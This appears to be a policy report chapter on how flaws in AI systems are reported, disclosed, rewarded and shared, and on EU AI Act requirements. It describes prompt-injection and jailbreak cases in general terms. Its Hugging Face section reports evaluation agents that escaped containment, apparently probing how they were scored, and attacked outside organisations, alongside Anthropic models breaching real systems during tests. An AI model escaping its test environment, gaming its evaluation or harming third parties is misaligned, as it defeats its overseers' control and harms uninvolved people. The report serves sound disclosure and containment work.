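The CVE programme accepts reports of flaws in AI products. Its AI working group has drafted guidance on when these flaws should get a CVE number, according to the CVE Board (2025) minutes from 1 October. The draft covers prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The Board asked for clearer guidance on how to distinguish a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit.

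A weakness is a general type of mistake, while a vulnerability is a particular case in a particular product. A related catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (2024), has had an entry covering prompt injection since 2024. If the bank's assistant leaks balances because it loads images from any server, that flaw is in one application, which has a version number and can be fixed, and the flaw can have a CVE number, as EchoLeak did. The underlying model's tendency to follow instructions in payment references is harder to catalogue this way, because nearly every language model shares it and no update removes it.

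NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that assigning a CVE number to an individual model is usually a mistake. It interprets CVE policy as covering only product weaknesses that break a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and says the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around the model. OpenAI (2025) similarly assigns CVE numbers to technical security vulnerabilities in its products that could reasonably compromise one of those three properties.

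This approach keeps the catalogue precise but leaves a gap. If an injection works on twenty companies' assistants because they all use one model, each company may receive a separate CVE number, or one may receive a number while the others hear nothing. McIlvenny thinks a coordinator can help by issuing CVE numbers and public notes that reach every affected vendor and the companies that build on their tools. But a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions and doesn't affect anyone's data or service may get no number, so customers have no common name to use when they ask their suppliers about it.

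The programme is also under strain from flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, participants described a growing load at every stage from checking reports to assigning numbers, and emphasised that more vulnerabilities don't automatically mean more risk. GitHub alone had issued more than 7,000 CVE numbers by August, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). A pilot that began that month lets OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily number flaws that their models find in certain software. The CVE Program's terms bar them from numbering a flaw that an attacker could reach only in a setup that is unsupported or has no real security relevance. Anyone who reports a flaw in an AI system now competes for attention with AI-generated reports, some of which are completely inaccurate.

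### Proposals for a reporting system

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors published the most detailed plan for AI flaw reporting, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The group came from machine learning, law, security and policy, and included people at Google, Microsoft, two bounty platforms and CERT/CC's parent institute. Longpre and Appel summarise the paper's three main proposals.

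Security researchers can report a flaw in an AI system using a standard flaw report. They name the system, say when they tested it, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and say which policy it violates. Tags help the recipient sort urgent reports from the rest, and a common format makes it easier to notice the same flaw in several companies' models.

The plan also calls for every provider of general-purpose AI to run a proper disclosure programme. The programme should accept anonymous reports, let people track the reports they submit, and cover safety flaws as well as security flaws. The provider should also promise not to take legal action against people who follow the programme's rules. Many companies provide only an email address, which meets few of these requirements.

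The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, from data suppliers to app developers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also decide how long to wait before telling the public and handle companies' requests for more time.

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that implements much of the first proposal. The team that built it included Longpre and others behind the 2025 plan. A reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool then shows only the relevant fields, up to about 30, six of which are compulsory. It produces a report that other programs can read, suggests recipients and lets the reporter choose among them.

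The survey by Longpre and colleagues shows why a single form might help. The existing forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide how quickly to act.

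A shared coordination centre is much further off. FLARE-AI doesn't store or assess reports, and it can't make a developer respond. At its launch, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One of these is CERT/CC, which already runs a platform for coordinating vulnerability disclosure. Its staff can review a report and arrange disclosure with the affected vendors. That gives AI researchers an experienced coordinator without anyone having to set up a new one, but CERT/CC has to persuade AI developers to take part. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes by having security researchers report flaws they had already found, but have yet to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

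By August 2025, 40% of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied paid for reports of flaws, and about 16% accepted formal reports without paying. Another 8% provided only a contact address, and 36% had no public channel. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among the companies that build models, 48% mentioned AI and 8% had no channel. The bank would therefore be more likely to find a way to report a flaw at its model's developer than at a smaller firm that sold it an AI tool.

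### Legal risks and safe harbours

A researcher who tests someone else's AI system may break the law or a contract even if she means no harm. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation, and companies can both sue under it and ask prosecutors to act. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Developers' terms of service add further restrictions. Longpre and Appel note that terms may ban "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, bans that could be read broadly enough to cover much ordinary testing. A developer can also end the research without going to court by closing the researcher's account.

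Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption that would cover work on the trustworthiness of generative AI. In October 2024 the Office recommended against it, finding that the obstacles they described came mainly from companies' terms and account bans rather than from copyright law's rule on technical locks. A separate exemption for good-faith security research remained in place. The proposed exemption would not have stopped developers from closing researchers' accounts, so researchers depend heavily on companies' promises.

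Such a promise is called a safe harbour. Longpre and Appel recommend a version in which the company commits not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke its testing rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. That is about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five.

How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends on its wording. If it covers only testing within a programme's scope, and that scope excludes jailbreaks, a researcher who reports a jailbreak may have no protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say this uncertainty puts some people off reporting at all. A promise not to sue may also leave the company free to close the researcher's account. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so if the bank invited the public to attack its assistant, the model's developer could still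 object.

Companies cannot exempt anyone from criminal law. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, possessing it even as evidence may be an offence. Few of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined warn people about this. FLARE-AI stops such a report at the first step and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities.

### What bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. Piao and colleagues counted how often vendors' policies included or excluded each kind of AI flaw. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, as did nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction. Prompt injection was in scope in ten of 14 cases, harmful or insecure output in ten of 22, jailbreaks in three of 11, and invented facts in one of seven. These numbers are small and cover only policies that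 mention AI, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies pay for reports of flaws that expose their customers' data or their own property, and are much less willing to pay for reports of output the model shouldn't have produced.

Bug bounty programs generally pay at least as much for AI flaws as for other flaws. Of 33 programs that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than they did for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than its highest reward for a traditional one.

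Injections and jailbreaks often receive different treatment. Google justifies this by saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, whereas an indirect injection lets a stranger reach somebody else's data. This reasoning accounts for harm to other customers, but not for a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon, which may harm people who have never used the product.

The table shows how the main developers handled reports of jailbreaks in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both have run into these obstacles in their own work and campaign for different rules.

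| Developer | Route for a jailbreak report | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction | Researcher must be accepted; a non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty | Researcher must be accepted; no publication without consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Open programme for Fable 5, unpaid | No non-disclosure agreement; publication once the timing is agreed; finder may tell other vendors |
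| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | Excluded from its vulnerability programme; no guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Excluded from its bounty |
| Meta | None described | Excluded from its vulnerability programme |

Anthropic uses both sets of rules, one in each of its two programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the open programme to outside pressure, since Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly had access to Fable 5 suspended over its cyber capabilities. The rules may also differ because a leaked weapons recipe could do more lasting harm than a leaked hacking technique. The open programme shows that a leading developer can accept reports without demanding permanent silence. Its main weakness is that it doesn't pay, and Anthropic itself has written that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious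 finder may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

Developers also rate the severity of each report, often on a scale they don't publish. They have a reason to underrate severity, because a successful jailbreak embarrasses them and they may have to pay a reward for it. An independent grader, or at least a published scale, would let researchers challenge a rating. Anthropic has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, but there is no agreed equivalent for other dangers.

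### What contests pay for

Contests pay people to attack chosen targets for a few weeks, unlike bounty programmes, which accept reports about a product as they come in. Gray Swan's latest contest opened on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection AI. It was the company's largest so far and covered only indirect prompt injection, with new scenarios planned each week until 2 November. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that contestants attack agents in simulated settings, that a person must direct any AI agent that takes part, and that anyone who ignores an agent's misconduct is barred from this contest and later ones. Gray Swan tests the simulations for ways agents could escape and monitors the agents for signs of it.

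Contestants face less legal risk than independent researchers because the organisers invite the attacks and supply the target. They also don't have to convince a vendor that they have found a flaw, since the rules define in advance what counts as one. But the sponsors choose what contestants test. A contestant who noticed a serious weakness in a real product, or a jailbreak outside the scenarios, would still need an ordinary reporting channel. Gray Swan also runs private contests, some of them on models without their usual safeguards. Participants in these contests are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements.

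Contests have attracted people whom security companies might never have hired, such as the Melbourne lawyer who was the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform. But agents are harder to attack than chatbots were, and the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Developers who rely on volunteers to find flaws will learn less if fewer skilled people take part. Gray Swan has added beginner lessons and training certificates to keep its community of about 15,000 from shrinking.

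### Should researchers publish their attacks?

Supporters of publication argue that vendors fix the flaws they expect the public to hear about. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests, and included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. A researcher who gets no real reply has little influence except the threat to publish. A developer's lawyers may even prefer secrecy, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue the developer for negligence later.

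Publishing flaws also helps the field learn, since most of what people know about weak defences comes from researchers who broke them and explained how. Other developers can check their own models for a published flaw, and a bank can decide whether to keep its AI assistant connected to customers' accounts. They can't do this if researchers have to keep the flaw secret permanently. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

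The argument for withholding details of a flaw in an AI system is that there is no patch to install. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a bank's website software, the bank can install an update that afternoon. But if she publishes a prompt that hijacks most language models, criminals can use it immediately, and the bank can only switch off or restrict its AI assistant. This may put many people at risk who had no part in the dispute between the researcher and the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour more disclosure, but they agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has blocked it. They cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking.

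The value of withholding an attack depends largely on whether attackers would find it anyway. A study by one of the two writers combined simple, already public techniques and found tens to hundreds of widely effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models. This suggests that hiding a single prompt does little to stop a determined attacker. But it also shows that people can build new attacks from published techniques, and an unskilled criminal may still depend on someone else's finished prompt.

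Setting a deadline for publishing a flaw settles most cases for ordinary software, but it works less well for AI systems, where the flaw may remain after the deadline passes. Ahmed and colleagues, who extracted books from commercial models, waited 90 days and found that their method still worked on some of them. Waiting for a complete repair would have meant waiting indefinitely, but publishing at the deadline exposed systems that were still vulnerable. The likely harm was to copyright holders, which made publication easier to justify than it would have been for a jailbreak that helps people make weapons.

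Researchers can also publish some parts of their findings and withhold others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. This seems better than permanent silence or full publication, because the arguments for secrecy apply mainly to the working prompt and hardly at all to the fact that a jailbreak exists, how serious it is or how long the developer took to respond. Those facts are of little use to a criminal but could help a bank choose between two models.

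## How do companies and governments share information on attacks?

Researchers often report a flaw before anyone has exploited it. Once someone has, other possible victims need to know too. If a bank finds a penny payment whose reference field contains instructions for its AI assistant, other banks with similar assistants could search their own records for the same wording. They can do so only if the first bank tells them, and it has reasons not to. The news might embarrass it, help a competitor or give evidence to a customer who wants to sue.

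Companies can cooperate in two ways that people often confuse. They can share information about attacks on AI systems, such as the hostile payment reference, and they can use AI to find flaws in ordinary software, such as the bank's login page, and coordinate the repairs. An organisation set up to coordinate repairs may be little help to a bank with a hijacked assistant, because there is often no faulty line of code to fix.

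The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a paper from an industry body of six large AI developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Sharing is continuous, usually voluntary, and runs in several directions. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set threshold, and the law often requires it. Incident response means containing the damage. The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. Its members have an interest in saying this because they would have to comply with such duties, but lawyers at a bank would probably give the same advice.

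### CISA's playbook

In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. The agency wrote it for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies, other US agencies and foreign governments.

The playbook came out of two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through an invented incident. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists among their aims finding out how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and what they and the government need from each other. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft of the playbook on an incident in financial services. In *Thoughts*, the commentator josephtlucas praised the exercise but objected that "information sharing" was too broad a problem. He wanted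 CISA to ask what each party lacks and what it would gain by taking part.

The playbook's checklists partly address his point. A company reports what happened, how it noticed, which systems were affected, what technical traces the attacker left and what the company has done so far. For the penny payment, the bank would supply the text of the reference, the address of the server that received the balance, and the name of the model behind the assistant. Another bank could use the text and the address to start searching its own logs the same day.

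The sender labels information to show who may see it, using the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams already use. Red restricts information to the people in the exchange. Amber allows recipients to tell colleagues and clients who need to know, and a stricter version of amber excludes clients. Recipients may share green information within the security community but not publish it, and clear information has no limit. For example, a bank reporting an attack could mark its own name red and the hostile wording green. The labels aren't legally binding, so the main penalty for ignoring one is losing other people's trust.

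CISA then checks the report, compares it with others and consults other agencies where necessary. It can warn its partners or publish an alert without naming the victim. CISA emphasises that all of this is voluntary.

Voluntary reporting depends on companies believing that someone will act on their reports, and CISA has lost many of the people who would do so. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* cites figures from a November 2026 hearing, according to which the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. The White House said later that month that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA was not part of the task force, and that experts thought its absence could make it difficult to work with infrastructure operators.

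### MITRE's catalogue and incident exchange

Companies can compare attacks more easily if they describe them in the same terms. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, and CISA built it into its general incident form in November 2026. MITRE's equivalent for AI systems is ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems.

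Unlike the NIST taxonomy, ATLAS follows an attack in stages, from studying the target to causing the harm, and lists techniques for each stage. In the bank's case, the stranger learns that the assistant reads payment references, plants an instruction in one and sends the balance out through an image. At another bank, the instruction might be worded differently and placed in an invoice, and the balance might leak through a link. If both banks use ATLAS, they can record the same techniques and notice that they have the same problem.

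In October 2024 MITRE added a way for organisations to share reports of incidents, which it developed with more than 15 companies, according to SecurityWeek. An organisation that submits an incident joins a group that receives protected, anonymised data about other members' incidents (IT Brew, 2024). MITRE accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks. It continued the wider project in May 2025, and the project's aims included incident sharing, new threats to generative AI and countermeasures (MITRE, 2025).

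Asking companies to share an incident in return for access to others' reports discourages them from reading those reports while hiding their own. It also leaves out a small bank that has never detected an attack, perhaps because nobody there knows what to look for. Anonymity makes companies more willing to report attacks, but it also makes it harder to ask the victim follow-up questions.

### Sharing between AI developers

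The Frontier Model Forum runs a narrower exchange. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (Frontier Model Forum, March 2025) reported that all the Forum's members had signed the agreement, after about a year of work with their experts and lawyers on what it should cover. Lawyers were involved partly because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, testified to Congress that the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

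The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, threats such as attempts to access a model without authorisation, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A developer could tell the others that its new model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computers, even if no attack has occurred. Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, a company that receives a rival's jailbreak can test its own model with it but can't use it in an advertisement.

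The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has helped them improve their systems. Neither the update nor the Forum's May paper says how many exchanges there have been or gives an example of an attack that one prevented. Because the exchanges are confidential, an independent researcher who reports a flaw to OpenAI still can't assume that Google will learn of it.

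The bank isn't a member, so it benefits only if its supplier improves the model. The Forum plans to bring in other leading developers first and is exploring information exchanges with governments.

The Coalition for Secure AI, which technology companies founded in 2024 under the standards body OASIS, shares security methods rather than reports of attacks. Its working groups write guidance on subjects such as the AI supply chain. A bank can use that guidance to design an assistant, but not to find out whether someone is attacking similar assistants this week.

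A newer proposal tries to fill this gap. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that includes NVIDIA, published plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft's principles include confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes reports of agents that tested a boundary and failed to cross it. But near misses are also the easiest incidents to keep quiet about, and SAFE is still a draft that cannot make anyone report them.

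### The planned AI information-sharing centre

Many industries already have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects threat information from its members and sends them warnings. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the centre would be the first of its kind not tied to one sector.

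The main argument for a centre for everyone who uses AI is that the same attack can work in different industries. The financial sector's existing centre can warn other banks about the penny payments, but a hospital whose assistant reads patients' messages is open to the same trick and belongs to a different centre. However, the shared centre's members would have little in common, and many of their incidents would interest only their own industry.

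The AI information-sharing centre was still only a plan in February 2026. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July, Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argued for a national AI threat fusion centre, which suggests that existing bodies had still not met the need.

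On 12 November, the White House task force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. A scheme limited to attacks that use AI could miss attacks made on AI systems without AI tools, such as when someone types an instruction into a payment reference by hand.

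### Using AI to find flaws in other software

Governments and companies moved faster to give defenders early access to AI models once the models became good at finding flaws in software. The same model can help a programmer repair a flaw or help a criminal exploit it, so it matters who gets access first. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from general release, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. This head start is useful only if the organisations fix what they find before others have an equally capable model, and it excludes everyone the developer didn't select.

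When many organisations search for flaws at once, they find the same ones. Suppose four companies use their models to search an open-source library that the bank uses, and each reports the same ten bugs to the volunteer who maintains it. The volunteer then has 40 reports to read and may have no time left to fix the bugs.

The US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, after President Trump ordered it in June. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes an official who said the aim was to avoid wasting resources on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities". Developers and infrastructure operators submit flaws that AI has found, and the clearinghouse confirms them, removes duplicates and decides which are most urgent. Engineers from industry and government then work on the repairs. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*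 says that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage Gold Eagle, and that it passes flaws to vendors through VINCE, the coordination platform at CERT/CC's parent institute. Gold Eagle therefore adds to the established disclosure procedure rather than replacing it.

The White House didn't name the participating companies, but Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that they include developers of open-source AI models. Mondaq also says liability and confidentiality are important questions for companies considering joining. Companies have reason to ask about both, because a collection of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to an intruder. Reuters reports that Trump told the National Security Agency and other bodies to arrange the collaboration. The NSA also exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, so a cautious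 vendor would want to know whether an agency could delay telling it about a flaw.

Gold Eagle can help protect AI systems when the flaw is in conventional software, such as a library that opens model files. It is poorly suited to the penny payment, which exploits the model itself.

### Why companies want legal protection

A company that shares details of an attack may break a privacy law or lead competition authorities to suspect it of colluding with rivals. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk. It lets companies monitor their own systems for security purposes and share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and the government. Companies that follow the Act's rules are protected from lawsuits over this monitoring and sharing, and competitors can share this information for security purposes without breaking antitrust law.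 Information that a company gives the government under the Act is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and agencies may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities.

In return, the company must first remove personal information it knows isn't directly related to the threat. The protection covers only the monitoring and the sharing. A customer can't sue the bank for telling others about the penny payment, but she can still sue it for having a badly designed assistant.

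The Act predates modern language models, so its definitions don't mention them. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. The underlying threat must be an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data. Conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service doesn't count. The table applies these definitions to AI cases, though a court might read them differently.

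| Information to share | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a payment reference | Very probably | It defeats a control that protects customers' records |
| Poisoned documents in a training set | Probably | They damage the integrity of a system's data |
| Distillation through thousands of false accounts | Uncertain | Breaking terms of service isn't enough, but the deception may be |
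| Jailbreak that yields weapons instructions | Doubtful | It may harm no system or data, and may only break the terms of service |
| Finding that a model can help to design a weapon | Very probably not | It describes an ability and not a threat to a computer system |

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers information about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, so its members share some information that the Act may not protect. This helps explain why they needed their own legal arrangements.

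A bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, Section 1706 of the annual defence bill would also update the government's sharing procedures and require it to keep the ability to share indicators in real time. Defining AI wouldn't by itself settle the doubtful cases in the table, because they depend on what counts as a threat.

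More urgently, the Act keeps expiring. Congress originally gave it ten years, to 30 September 2025. It has lapsed twice since then, including during the 2025 government shutdown (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). In September 2026, a temporary funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

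Almost nobody in the dispute opposes information sharing itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep the ten-year extension in the defence bill, but senators had voted in July against starting debate on their version of the bill, for reasons unrelated to the Act. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) described a standoff of more than a year.

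Congress had not renewed the Act by 23 November. In early December, it had also not agreed on government funding, which runs out on the same day as the Act, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. The September extension was part of a funding bill, so another short extension could pass the same way.

If the Act lapses again, information that companies shared before the expiry date stays protected. Companies may still share information afterwards, but their lawyers have to check each exchange against other applicable laws, which could take longer than the attack. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports warnings from industry groups and federal officials that a lapse could discourage sharing. It also quotes Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, who calls short renewals counterproductive.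 These predictions are plausible, but they come largely from people who want the Act renewed. Comparing the number of reports before and during the two lapses would provide better evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a large public library of AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026).

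| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, publish reports |

OpenAI connected the attack with its own test a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. During that week, anyone trying to identify the attacker would have had good reason to look for criminals or a foreign state. The outside reports came almost six weeks after the disclosure.

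METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. Other developers also give their agents scored tests, so they could learn more from that explanation than from a list of network addresses.

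None of the existing channels fits the case well. Hugging Face isn't among the Forum's six members, so the Forum's agreement gave OpenAI a way to warn its competitors but not the victim. MITRE's exchange is designed for sharing anonymised lessons. Hugging Face could have used CISA's playbook to share technical traces with other companies, but a developer that hasn't noticed its agents' behaviour has no information to contribute.

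Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the UK AI Security Institute reported in early August "sustained, potentially harmful activity" by OpenAI and Anthropic models against real people and organisations.

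### Containing cyber tests

Developers need to test whether agents can break into computers, but the agents that are best at this are also the most likely to escape the test environment. A developer should therefore have a separate team attack the environment before putting any agent in it. That team can also check that the environment contains no working passwords and no route to a real organisation.

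The number of agents matters as well. Suppose each has a chance of one in a thousand of reaching the outside during a test. With a single agent the developer could reasonably accept that risk. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one gets out is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

Agents that communicate are not independent, and this can increase the risk because the first to find a way out of the test can tell the others. A developer can't assume that a test that was safe with ten agents will be safe with a thousand.

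Containment can still fail, so somebody outside the test environment has to watch what leaves it and have the authority to stop the test at once. An alarm on any connection to an unapproved address would be more useful than a review of the agents' transcripts a week later. Strict isolation makes some tests less realistic, since an agent without internet access can't show what it would do online. Developers can reduce this problem by building imitation websites and companies for the agents to attack, though that takes work and the agents may notice they are fake.

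Developers also need to be able to answer a victim quickly. If each developer recorded the network addresses its tests use and staffed a contact point day and night, an organisation under attack could ask the leading laboratories whether the traffic was theirs. A developer that found a match in its records could confirm it and stop the agents within hours.

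## What do laws and standards require?

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming the attacks that certain AI systems must withstand. Article 15 covers systems in sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, but in July 2026 the EU postponed it until at least December 2027. Article 55, which already applies, covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. US federal rules are mostly voluntary, and the state laws that bind developers focus on catastrophes.

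### Who has to comply with Article 15

Article 15 applies only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends on what a system is for. According to the National Law Review, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

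If our bank lends to people in the EU, the AI Act treats its three AI systems differently. The model that decides who can borrow is high-risk, but the fraud model isn't, because the Act's list of high-risk uses exempts fraud detection. The chat assistant isn't on the list either, so the Act mainly requires the bank to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. That rule has been in force since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 15 therefore doesn't require the system that a stranger can attack with a penny payment to resist that attack. Data protection law and financial regulation still require the bank to keep customers' data secure, but neither lists attacks on AI.

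The duty falls on the system's provider. The amended AI Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and then sells it or uses it under their own name. A bank that commissions a credit model from an outside firm and runs it under the bank's name is the provider, so the bank is responsible for whatever that firm put in the training data.

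### Five attacks and five verbs

Article 15 deals with attackers in its fifth paragraph, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*. High-risk systems must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a weakness in a system to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it works. The solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, and must address "where appropriate" the AI-specific weaknesses that the paragraph lists.

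| Term in Article 15(5) | What it could mean for the credit model |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A broker plants loan records that teach the model to trust his clients |
| Model poisoning | The bank builds on a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An applicant adjusts harmless-looking details until the model approves him |
| Confidentiality attacks | An outsider works out who was in the training data, or copies the model |
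| Model flaws | The model's design lets an odd combination of answers produce a very high score |

Unlike the other terms, the last one, model flaw, refers to a condition of the model rather than something an attacker does. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282) defines a model flaw as a weakness in design, architecture, configuration or implementation, and notes that such flaws exist whether or not anyone attacks.

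For each item, the solutions must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The Act doesn't define these five verbs, but they form a sensible sequence. Suppose the broker has sent the bank hundreds of staged borrowers who share an unusual job title and promptly repay small loans.

- To prevent the attack, the bank limits how much of its training data can come from any one broker.
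- To detect it, the bank trains a second model without his records and looks for applicants whose scores change sharply.
- To respond, it goes back to the previous model and has staff decide the affected applications.
- To resolve the problem, it deletes the staged records and retrains.
- To control the damage from attacks that nobody notices, it caps the loans that the model may approve without a person.

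Of these measures, only the cap works even if nobody knows that an attack has happened. The draft standard treats "control" similarly, as limiting or containing an attack's consequences over time.

The words "where appropriate" qualify the list of measures but not the general duty of resilience. If the bank trains its credit model from scratch, it can reasonably skip measures against poisoned pre-trained components. It can't use the expense of a defence as a reason to skip resilience altogether, though it can argue about how much resilience the risk justifies.

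### Does Article 15 cover prompt injection?

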